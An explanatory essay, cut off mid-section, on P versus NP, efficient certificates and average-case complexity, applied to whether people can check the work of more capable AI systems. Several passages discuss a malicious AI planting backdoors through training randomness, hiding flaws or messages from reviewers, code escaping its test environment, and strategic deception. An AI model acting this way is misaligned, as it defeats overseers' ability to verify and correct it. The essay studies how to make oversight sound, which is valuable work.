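# Which AI Oversight Tasks Resemble NP Problems with Efficient Certificates

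## What is an efficient certificate, and what does P versus NP say about checking?

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. One of its central classes, NP, contains the yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Sudoku is a rough illustration, since filling in the grid may take an hour but checking a finished grid takes a minute. Some AI safety researchers have applied this idea to AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them. The overseer (the person, institution or weaker AI system that decides whether to accept an AI system's output) might be able to check work it could not do itself. How often this is possible depends on which kinds of work resemble problems in NP, and the definition of NP is stricter than the Sudoku comparison suggests.

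### Decision problems and polynomial time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that one can ask about any input of a given kind. "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and each number is an instance of it. The number 7 is a yes instance, and 91 is a no instance because it equals 7 × 13.

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps, on every input of length n, stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions grow much faster. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to finish that many. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and theorists call such algorithms "efficient".

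### Certificates and verifiers

Take the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2. Can some of them, each used at most once, add up to 9? This is an instance of the subset-sum problem. Six numbers have only 63 non-empty subsets, so a patient person could try them all. A hundred numbers have about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that copes with every list. (If the numbers are small, a table of reachable totals settles the matter quickly. The troublesome lists contain numbers with many digits.)

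For the target 9 the answer is yes, and the subset {4, 5} proves it. Anyone who doubts the answer can confirm that 4 and 5 are both on the list and then add them. The subset is a certificate, also called a witness: a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. The procedure that reads the instance with its certificate and accepts or rejects is the verifier. A decision problem belongs to NP if there are a polynomial p and a verifier V, running in time polynomial in the length of the instance, such that for every instance x:

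*x is a yes instance exactly when some string y, of length at most p(|x|), makes V(x, y) accept.*

Here |x| is the length of x. In the subset-sum problem, x is the list of numbers and the target, y is a proposed subset, and V checks that the subset's numbers are in the list and add up to the target.

Checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many to try. But a verifier given a list of 300 names has to look up only 44,850 pairs.

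The words "exactly when" in the definition impose two requirements, completeness and soundness. A verifier is complete if it accepts every right answer that comes with the proper evidence, and sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever evidence comes with it. A subset-sum verifier that adds correctly but doesn't check that each number is used only once is unsound. It would accept 12 + 12 + 4 + 2 as proof that the list can make 30, even though no subset of the list adds up to 30. A verifier that considers only subsets of two numbers is sound but incomplete, because it never accepts a false total but rejects the target 26, which takes five of the numbers to reach.

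Soundness covers every possible y, including one that somebody has built to mislead. Using a sound verifier therefore doesn't require trusting the source of the certificate, which is largely why it appeals for overseeing an AI system whose motives are in doubt. Soundness is also demanding, because a checker that catches all the honest mistakes in a test set may still have a hole like the one above, and a capable search for answers the checker accepts will tend to find it. In NP, the verifier reads one fixed string and makes no errors. Interactive proofs let the verifier question whoever supplies the answer, and they allow a small probability of error.

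### Existential and universal claims

There is a short proof that the same six numbers cannot make 30. The 34 is too large to use, and the other five total only 26. They cannot make 13 either, but because 26 is more than 13, the proof needs two cases. If the subset includes the 12, the rest must add up to 1, and every number in the list is larger than that. If it leaves out the 12, the remaining small numbers total 14, so reaching 13 would mean also leaving out a 1, which the list doesn't contain. On a long list of large numbers, such cases can multiply until the proof is about as long as a search through all the subsets, and no known method gives every "no" answer a short proof.

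The two answers differ in logical form. "Some subset adds up to 9" is an existential claim, meaning that it says something exists, so one example proves it. "No subset adds up to 30" is a universal claim, meaning that it covers every case, so one counterexample would refute it but no single example can prove it. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers are existential claims with short, checkable examples. The class coNP contains the problems whose *no* answers have such certificates. For example, "Do all subsets miss the target?" is in coNP because a subset that hits the target is a quick proof that the answer is no. The same distinction applies in ordinary work. An input that crashes a program proves the existential claim that the program has a bug, but a thousand successful runs do not prove the universal claim that it has none.

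The claim that a solution exists can be much easier to check than the claim that no better one does, as a record-setting route through Sweden shows. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 Swedish places in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could add up the distances and confirm the existential claim that a tour of that length exists. Proving that no tour is shorter took another fourteen months. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69. They closed the gap in May 2004 and proved Helsgaun's route optimal, after computation equal to about 85 years on a single machine.

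A universal claim sometimes has a short certificate. To call a number prime is to claim that no smaller number except 1 divides it, and the obvious evidence would be a long list of failed divisions. Number theorists found a short certificate instead, and MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) dates the knowledge that primality testing is in NP to the mid-1970s. In 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P, so a computer can test primality efficiently without a certificate. The universal form of a claim therefore suggests that it may lack a short certificate, but doesn't prove it. Someone may find a structure that reduces checking every case to checking one object, though for many universal claims nobody has.

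### Problems that lie outside NP

Deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology is a standard example of a problem in coNP that is probably not in NP. A tautology is a formula that is true for every setting of its variables, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". One setting that makes a formula false proves that it is not a tautology, so the problem is in coNP. Proving that a formula with n variables *is* a tautology means showing that none of its 2ⁿ settings makes it false. Theorists doubt that a short proof always exists, but they have not proved that some tautologies lack one. The tautology problem is among the hardest in coNP, so if its yes answers had short certificates, those of every problem in coNP would too, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers expect the two to differ.

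The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, we could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever H outputs, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

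The halting problem also shows why the definition of NP limits the length of a certificate. If a program stops, a record of its run proves this to anyone who replays it, but no computable function bounds the record's length, so the record may not be short. If a program never stops, there is in general no finite record that proves it. With a time limit of a million steps, anyone can find out whether a program stops in time by running it for that many steps.

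### What P versus NP asks, and where the question stands

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. P versus NP is the question of whether the reverse is also true, so that a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose yes answers it can efficiently check.

P versus NP is about yes-or-no questions, but the answer also determines whether certificates can be found quickly. Suppose a fast program could determine whether any subset of a list adds up to a given total. To find a subset of {3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2} that adds up to 9, we can remove the numbers one at a time, run the program after each removal, and put a number back if 9 is no longer possible. We can remove 3, 34, 12 and 2, but we have to put back 4 and 5, so after six runs we have the subset {4, 5}. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, an overseer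 could find certificates as well as check them, and would have much less need for an AI system to supply them.

Subset sum, the search for mutual friends and tens of thousands of other problems are NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Their number is part of the case that P and NP differ. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Scott Aaronson put the odds that they differ at about 99% in 2014. He pointed out that researchers had also placed tens of thousands of problems in P, and that a single efficient translation from an NP-complete problem to one of these would make P equal NP. Half a century of work had produced no such translation, despite many near misses. One near miss involves covering a set of n items with as few of the available subsets as possible. A simple efficient method always comes within a factor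 of ln(n) of the best answer, and an unrelated proof shows that an efficient method that always did even slightly better would make P equal NP.

This is good evidence, though weaker than it was. Aaronson used near misses of the same kind to argue that the NP-complete logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI model disproved that conclusion in October 2026 by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that is still far slower than polynomial time.

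Opinion in the field has moved towards P ≠ NP. Gasarch polled theorists and others in 2002, 2012 and 2019, with 100 to 152 respondents each time. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, reports that 61%, 83% and 88% of respondents, respectively, expected P and NP to differ. Gasarch's own summary, *And the winner is Harambe!* (Computational Complexity, 2019), puts the 2019 figure at about 80%. Both give 99% for the respondents with the most expertise.

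As of December 2026, P versus NP is still open, although AI systems settled many related problems this year. Aaronson (2026), on the page headed *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, noted that P ≠ NP was missing from the 372 results that OpenAI released in October after trying its model on about 4,000 problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. That does not settle P versus NP, because general programs may be much more powerful than these algebraic computations. A proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including odd ones. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a hypothetical one that looks for groups of mutual friends by comparing two eigenvalues (numbers computed from the table of who knows whom), without examining any group of people.

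Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. Aaronson may be more hopeful. The Czech technology site Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* that the November results made him feel for the first time that a proof might not be far off. Fortnow's timing deserves somewhat less weight because in June he described a huge gap between the problems AI was then solving and the Millennium Prize problems, which include P versus NP. By the end of November, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of those problems.

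### What the definition leaves out

A polynomial-time check can still be too slow to use. A verifier that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is efficient by definition, but it could need 10¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of ten symbols. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. Certificates can also be too long for a person to read. If a task description has 1,000 symbols and the certificate may be as long as the cube of that, the overseer could receive a billion symbols, which would take nearly two years to read without a break at an ordinary pace. An overseer needs a check that fits the available time and budget, and membership in NP does not guarantee one.

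Even if a problem is in NP, checking a solution may not be faster than finding one. NP contains all of P, including problems for which the fastest known check is to solve the problem again.

The definition also requires only that a certificate exist, not that anyone can find it. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product and can prove at any time that they are its factors. A stranger who sees only the product has to search for them, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for doing so on an ordinary computer. An AI system can be in a similar position if it reaches a correct answer to a problem in NP by pattern or by luck and has no certificate to offer. The answer is then checkable in principle, but the overseer has no certificate to check.

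## How has P versus NP been used to argue that people can oversee AI?

In 2022, OpenAI planned to make advanced AI systems safe by having AI systems do much of the necessary research. Jan Leike, who then led the company's alignment work (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that AI systems produce the research while people evaluate it. This saves effort only if evaluating research takes less work than doing it. Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation as a very general rule. In his earlier post *Alignment MVP*, he had claimed only that it is "often" easier.

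### Leike's argument and his exceptions

The formal argument is that if P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Leike added that this also holds in practice, for instance when searching for proofs or for values that make a logical formula true. This is correct, but it covers only problems in NP. He relied on analogies for the separate claim that judging a research proposal resembles such a problem.

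Spectators can tell who is winning at football or StarCraft without being able to play at that level, and he thinks no sport would be worth watching if they couldn't. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies judge their employees' work with far less effort than the work takes. If they couldn't, promotions and firings would be close to random. He also cited an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where separate committees mostly agreed about papers that took months to write and hours to review.

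In several of these cases, the evaluator can see the results. The scoreboard counts goals already scored, phone reviewers have used the phone, and a manager can watch an employee's results for months. An overseer deciding whether to run a program or adopt a plan must judge it before there are any results. Leike himself gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample among consumer products. Buyers would need a laboratory to test them, and many supplements don't contain what their labels claim.

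He also named tasks for which the rule generally fails. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Hashing a picture of a dog (computing a short fingerprint of the file, from which nobody can practically recover the picture) is easier than telling whether a given fingerprint came from a dog picture. The hash is a milder exception, because the picture is an easily checked certificate for the claim "this is the hash of a dog picture". Anyone can hash the picture and compare the result with the given fingerprint. The checker is stuck only if the picture is missing or if the claim is that *no* dog picture has this hash.

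Two caveats in the same post matter more for oversight. Leike accepted that an input built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than an ordinary one. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would miss it. He also doubted that reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it, for instance because it might break out of its test environment. Rice's theorem gives some reason for this doubt, because no program can determine, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, such as ever deleting a file. Leike conceded that rewriting the code from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

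He had one more argument for optimism. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human research would face the same problem, because a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. But reviewers of human work mostly have to find honest mistakes, and seldom have to assume that the author has deliberately hidden a flaw.

### Wentworth's halting program

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample. In his LessWrong forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP is by definition a collection of problems with easily checked solutions. People who have thought a lot about P versus NP have therefore learned only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy.

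His counterexample uses the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one line that prints a word, but no method can check, for every program, whether it halts.

Several commenters replied that Wentworth's example uses "generate" to mean choosing an instance, whereas in P versus NP it means solving an instance that somebody else has chosen. If the instance is fixed, checking can never be harder than solving, since a verifier can always run the solver. The halting program is therefore not a counterexample to any claim in P versus NP. It is still relevant to oversight because, as in Wentworth's example, an overseer usually has to find out whether an object that an AI system has produced has the desired property.

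When an object is hard to check, an overseer can ask for more than the object itself. One commenter's example is a semiprime, a product of two primes. A large semiprime is easy to make but very hard to recognise, unless the maker also provides the two factors. Overseers can also restrict what they accept. A program without loops or recursive calls always halts, so a reviewer could insist on that form where the task allows it. Similarly, some websites accept only a simpler formatting language from users because raw HTML is hard to screen for harmful content.

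### The pile of sand and the adversary

A commenter under the same post thought that Wentworth had shown only that borderline cases are hard. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a definition of "tall". The overseer can ask for a taller pile instead of judging that one. Similarly, if someone asked for a program that halts and received one that halts only if the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, it would be sensible to ask for a different program.

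The reply in defence of the post was that the real difficulty is an adversary. A verifier has to work for every possible input, and an adversary looks for inputs on which it fails. Asking for another attempt works only if the overseer notices that something is doubtful, and the adversary is trying to fool the overseer as well as the verifier. Unclear code does little harm if the reviewer sends it back, so the danger is code that looks clear but isn't, which soundness is meant to exclude.

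The two sides also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. The post's defender said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. The other commenter answered that nobody would then dare to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud.

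Which of them is right depends on how much harm a single missed flaw can do. Suppose an AI system plants 20 flaws, and a check has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The check will almost certainly catch at least one, which may be enough to expose the system. But the probability that it catches all 20 is only about 12%, which is far too low if one missed flaw can do irreparable harm.

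The sand-pile commenter then suggested using the asymmetry a second time, by having AI systems report security holes in code. Finding out whether code has a hole may be extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of one is fairly easy. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* similarly describes a second language model that points out possible bugs for a person to confirm. Such a report is a certificate that a bug exists. As another commenter objected, it doesn't show that no bugs remain. People can fix everything the AI reports and still have no reason to believe that the program is safe.

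As a test, the sand-pile commenter asked for a vulnerability that is hard to recognise even after someone points it out. Entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking but malicious C programs had not supplied one, since laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were shown. The post's defender thought this was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice the counterexamples that mattered. In software, someone who reports a vulnerability can settle such a dispute by using it to break into a test system, so nobody has to follow the reasoning.

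Some claims are harder for an overseer to check. One commenter observed that "this plan contains no hidden message" resembles a coNP claim, because showing someone the plan doesn't prove the claim. Deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be closer to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Many questions about who can force a win in a game are of this kind, since a winning strategy needs an answer to every move the opponent might make.

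### Choosing a refrigerator

Wentworth later argued that most real-world problems lie outside NP. His example, in the comments under his *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is buying the refrigerator that best fits his long-term values. To make this an NP problem, he would have to write a procedure that accepts the right refrigerator and rejects the others. He has no idea how to do so, because his long-term values differ from both the values he states and those his choices reveal. Even a mathematical proof from an AI system that one refrigerator was best wouldn't help, since he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

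Another commenter agreed that the task isn't in NP but thought this was a misleading way to describe the difficulty. Counting how many settings of the variables make a logical formula true is probably outside NP too, but it can be done slowly by trying every setting and keeping a tally, and more computing power helps. Nobody can describe any method for finding the best refrigerator, because nobody has written down what "best" means, and more computing power can't supply that criterion. If Wentworth could write a quickly computable function that scored each refrigerator, the problem would be in P, because he could score them all and pick the highest.

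Wentworth also described a case where the criterion is clear but the evidence is missing. A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once and fails if any part is faulty. Even after the launch fails, the worker who built the backup connector can't tell whether that part was to blame without a large and costly investigation.

### What Wentworth and Christiano disagree about

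Wentworth's post is mainly about his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback. Wentworth's best guess was that Christiano considers verification generally easy, and therefore expects people to be able to delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth disagrees, based on the products in his own house. He expects that if he researched a keyboard, chair or water bottle in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects AI-produced research to have faults that people fail to notice in the same way.

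Christiano did not reply. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* explained that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety since starting work for the US government. Two other alignment researchers, Mark Xu and Rohin Shah, made the corrections. Xu wrote that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy, and that he is good at hiring because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone does a job well. The hiring example also slightly weakens Leike's analogy with employers.

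Shah objected to the logic because "verification is easier than generation" compares the difficulty of two tasks, whereas "verification is easy" describes only one. A refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample to the comparison only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than finding the faults. Shah was right about this, but an overseer also needs verification to be feasible. If finding a solution takes a thousand years and checking it takes a hundred, checking is much easier but still takes too long to be useful.

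Xu also accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to verify to the claim that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that even one such property is enough to cause a problem if human survival depends on it. His candidates included whether an AI system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI. Xu replied that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect, and that catching the simpler ones would give developers a reason to stop and change how they train their systems. He did not expect such screening to be reliable on its own.

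A product can pass a check and still lack something the buyer cares about. Anyone can easily and reliably verify that a chair holds a person and feels comfortable. But Wentworth complained that chairs, desks and screens often force the neck into an awkward angle, which people adjust to without noticing until their neck hurts hours later.

More recently, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and that there is more reason for optimism about automating those.

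### Wei's list

The AI researcher Jason Wei has listed the features that make a task easy to verify, though he was interested in training AI systems rather than overseeing them. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
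- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Wei also gives cases where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation sometimes makes checking faster. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem at once, and good test cases make a program quick to check. Someone still has to prepare the key or tests, and that work is most worthwhile when they can be used to check many answers.

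A list for overseers has to differ from Wei's in two places. First, it has to require soundness. Wei asks that the check track quality closely, which concerns typical solutions, and a high correlation on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee soundness. Overseers need that guarantee because, as Wei observes, AI training can optimise almost anything people can measure, including a flawed measure. Second, the list has to require that the check cover everything important, which Wei's does not. He says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, but clicking through the pages doesn't show whether the site leaks passwords.

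### Does oversight need P to differ from NP?

In the comments under his 2024 post, Wentworth put the chance that P equals NP at 10–15%, yet he doubts that people can check delegated work. These views are compatible. If P differs from NP, some problems with checkable answers are hard to solve, but an overseer can't infer from this whether the answer to a particular task is checkable.

A useful gap between finding an answer and checking it doesn't require P to differ from NP. Finding the owner of a telephone number in a printed directory of a million names may take a million look-ups, but checking takes only one if someone supplies the page and line. Both tasks are easy in the complexity-theory sense, so the gap would remain even if P equalled NP.

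Suppose that P did equal NP, through an algorithm fast enough to use. Certificates would still work, and overseers could also check many claims that have no known short certificate today. For example, a fast program for subset sum would output "no" for the six numbers in the previous section and the target 30, which would prove the universal claim that no subset adds up to 30. Reading a "no" as a "yes" in this way would work for every problem in coNP. An overseer could check that a program with limits on its running time and input length never deletes a file, without help from the AI system that wrote it. Even some claims of the form "for every attack there is a defence" would become checkable, as long as the attacks and defences were short and easy to test.

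Such an algorithm would also do harm. It would break the digital signatures that people use to confirm that nobody has altered a record, and it would help attackers find vulnerabilities in software. Some obstacles in this debate would also remain. The halting problem would still be unsolvable, Wentworth would still lack a definition of the best refrigerator, and the effects of the bison diet would still take years to appear.

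The argument for oversight therefore depends on efficient, sound checks, not on P ≠ NP. People would want to delegate a task because it is hard, but whether they can safely accept the result depends on the evidence that comes with it.

### Five conditions for checking an AI system's work

The debate yields five conditions that an oversight task should meet if certificates are to do the work that Leike hoped for:

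1. **There is a stated criterion.** Someone has written down what counts as an acceptable answer, precisely enough for a checker to apply. Choosing the best refrigerator fails this condition.
2. **Short evidence is available at decision time.** The overseer has it before accepting the answer, and it is short enough to examine. A new diet fails, because the evidence takes years to arrive.
3. **The check is far cheaper than the task.** An overseer who can't do the task can't afford a check that costs as much. Adding two 900-digit numbers fails, although no harm follows if a trusted computer can redo the sum.
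4. **The check is sound against answers selected to pass it.** It rejects wrong answers even when a capable system has searched for ones that look right. A reviewer who doesn't know about the random-number backdoor fails to provide this.
5. **The criterion covers what matters.** An answer that meets it is good enough for the purpose the overseer has in mind. The chair that is comfortable for an hour and hurts the neck by evening fails.

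Completeness is not on the list, because an overseer can often tolerate rejecting good work. Leike imagines an AI system that writes code relying on its intuition, without evidence, that some number is prime. The overseer should discard the code, whether the intuition is right or the system is trying to slip in a bug. Rejecting correct code may force people to use a slower program or do the task themselves, and a check that rejects nearly everything is useless. Leike thought even a large burden of this kind might be acceptable in alignment research.

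One of his examples comes close to meeting all five conditions. He suggests an AI system that takes a formal mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. The statement is the criterion and the proof is the evidence. A simple program can check each step, usually with far less work than finding the proof took, and a correct checker accepts no false proof, whoever wrote it. For the fifth condition, people still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what the researchers wanted to know, because the program doesn't check that.

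## Does worst-case hardness say anything about the cases an overseer meets?

P versus NP concerns the worst inputs. A problem is outside P if every fast algorithm gets some inputs wrong, even if one of those algorithms is right on all but one input in a trillion. An overseer sees only inputs from a particular source, such as a company's codebase or an AI system, and P ≠ NP doesn't determine whether hard cases are common, rare or absent there.

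### Problems with a source of inputs

Complexity theorists describe the source of inputs as a probability distribution. A distributional problem is a pair (L, D), where L is a decision problem and D gives the probability of each input of each length. Subset sum becomes a distributional problem once somebody specifies how to generate the lists, for instance by drawing a hundred random numbers below 10³⁰.

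"Easy on average" is awkward to define. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity* why it can't simply mean that the average running time is polynomial. Suppose all strings of n bits are equally likely, and an algorithm takes n² steps on every string except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. That string adds only one step to the average. On a slower machine that squares every running time, the same string takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average, which becomes exponential. The same algorithm would then count as easy on one machine and hard on the other. Using the median doesn't work either, because an algorithm could take exponential time on 30% of inputs and still have a fast median.

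Leonid Levin's definition from 1986 allows slow cases as long as slower ones are correspondingly rarer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that, for every n and T:

*Pr[the algorithm takes more than T steps on an input of length n] ≤ p(n) / Tᶜ.*

In the example, moving to the slower machine only halves c, so the algorithm is easy on average on both.

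An algorithm that meets Levin's definition is always right but sometimes slow. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* also considers algorithms that always finish quickly but are sometimes wrong. The difference matters to an overseer, who can notice that a slow check hasn't returned a result and reject the work. When a check returns a wrong result, the overseer sees no sign of the error and may accept a bad answer.

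Theorists usually require D to be samplable, meaning that an efficient program with access to random bits can generate inputs with the right probabilities. Without some restriction on D, the average case would be no easier than the worst, because there is a distribution for which any algorithm that does well on average yields one that does well on every input. Samplability is also a realistic requirement for oversight, since an AI system that produces work with limited compute is itself a sampler.

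### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds consistent with what theorists knew, and illustrated them with a story. A teacher, Professor Grouse, asks a class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Gauss does it at once. Grouse becomes obsessed with finding a problem that Gauss can't solve. Because he must later show the class an answer, he can use only problems whose solutions are short and easy to check.

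- In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something close to it is true. Gauss can turn any method for checking solutions into a method for finding them, so Grouse has no chance.
- In Heuristica, some instances of NP problems are hard, but every NP problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution.
- In Pessiland, Grouse can easily generate hard problems, but he can't produce hard problems together with their solutions. There are no one-way functions, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.
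- In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist. Grouse picks a secret x, computes f(x) and asks for any input that gives this output. He knows an answer, and Gauss can't find one.
- In Cryptomania, two strangers can also agree on a secret over a public channel, as web browsers and servers try to do.

Everyday encryption is secure only in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Nobody has proved that we live in either, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule out Heuristica or Pessiland.

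Pessiland raises the question of whether Grouse could know that his problems have solutions. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*, review their proof that he could. If NP is hard on average at every large enough input length, someone can efficiently generate problems that all have solutions, even though no efficient algorithm reliably finds those solutions. Knowing that a claim is true therefore doesn't necessarily make its certificate easier to find.

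Heuristica makes it hard to draw practical conclusions from P ≠ NP, because hard problems exist there but are themselves hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. Impagliazzo gives two reasons why Heuristica might still differ from Algorithmica in practice, even though real-life problems seldom come from such a long search.

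Problems often grow out of the solutions to earlier ones. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as it took to reach, counting all the earlier work. If the first takes time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve. The second then takes 3T to reach and 6T to solve, and the third takes 9T to reach and 18T to solve. The total time triples with each problem, so after ten problems it is 59,049T. A long research programme could therefore become infeasible even though each problem was easy relative to the effort of reaching it.

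His other reason concerns circuit design, where an engineer wants the smallest circuit that computes a given function. In Algorithmica, the engineer could first build a fast test for whether a circuit is correct, and then search for the smallest circuit that passes. In Heuristica, the test would work on most circuits, but the search produces unusually small ones, and those may be exactly the ones on which the test fails. An overseer has the same difficulty whenever an AI system finds its output by searching for something that passes a check.

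### Turning worst-case hardness into average-case hardness

To rule out Heuristica, theorists would have to prove that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. They can do this for some individual problems. In the discrete logarithm problem, the solver receives gˣ, computed as a remainder on division by a prime p, and has to find x. Multiplying a difficult instance by gʳ for a random r gives gˣ⁺ʳ, which is a random instance for the same p and g, and subtracting r from its solution gives x. An algorithm that solves 1% of random instances can therefore solve any instance after about a hundred attempts on average, with a quick calculation to check each answer. This means that for fixed p and g, the most difficult instance is not much harder than a typical one.

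NP-complete problems probably can't be disguised so simply. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a reduction which chooses all its questions in advance cannot base average-case hardness in NP on an NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level, which most theorists doubt. The hierarchy consists of problems that can be stated using a quick test on short strings and a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". NP problems need only "there is", while "for every attack there is a defence" has one alternation. Holenstein and Künzler (2018) simplified parts of the proof in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*. They note that cryptographers do have such reductions for lattice problems, but that the worst-case problems involved lie in both NP and coNP and so are unlikely to be NP-complete. Ilango and Lombardi give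 a general way to get from worst-case to average-case hardness using obfuscation, which scrambles programs but keeps them working, though their results need assumptions beyond P ≠ NP.

The main advance is a theorem in Hirahara's *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (2021). If every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average for every samplable distribution, then an algorithm can solve each of them in time 2^O(n/log n), even on the worst inputs. For n = 1,000, n/log n is about 100, so this is a large saving over 2ⁿ but still far from polynomial time. Equivalently, if some problem in the hierarchy takes longer than this in the worst case, then some problem in the hierarchy is hard on average.

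Hirahara also proved a result for NP itself, about problems whose yes instances each have exactly one certificate. If one of these problems has no algorithm running in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n, then some problem in NP is hard on average. Both results assume something much stronger than P ≠ NP.

Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, did not close the distance between 2^O(n/log n) and polynomial time, but they worked out what closing it would take. Their result concerns compression. Given a string, a time limit of t steps and a length s, the task is to tell whether some program of length at most s prints the string within t steps, or whether no program of about that length prints it even with extra time. In the standard version the extra time is generous, and t may grow to t² or some higher power. In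 the mild version, the limit grows only from t to t plus a polynomial in the string's length. The mild version is harder because it leaves fewer borderline strings on which either answer is acceptable. (Their programs can also use randomness and consult a source of answers to problems in the hierarchy.)

They proved that ruling out Heuristica for the polynomial hierarchy is equivalent to proving that a fast algorithm for the standard version would yield one for the mild version. This step works if algorithms only have to do well on average, and in that case Goldberg and colleagues could remove the extra time altogether. For the worst case, they found that no proof can establish the step if it would still be valid when every computation could consult the same outside source of answers. Many proofs in complexity theory are of this kind. Ruling out Heuristica for NP would also rule it out for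 the hierarchy, so anyone who does so would have to overcome this obstacle.

As of December 2026, it is still possible that P ≠ NP but every problem in NP is easy on the inputs people meet in practice.

### SAT solvers and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Experience with the NP-complete problem SAT shows how far difficulty in practice can differ from worst-case theory. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. In 3SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, each with at most three alternatives, such as "a, or b, or not c".

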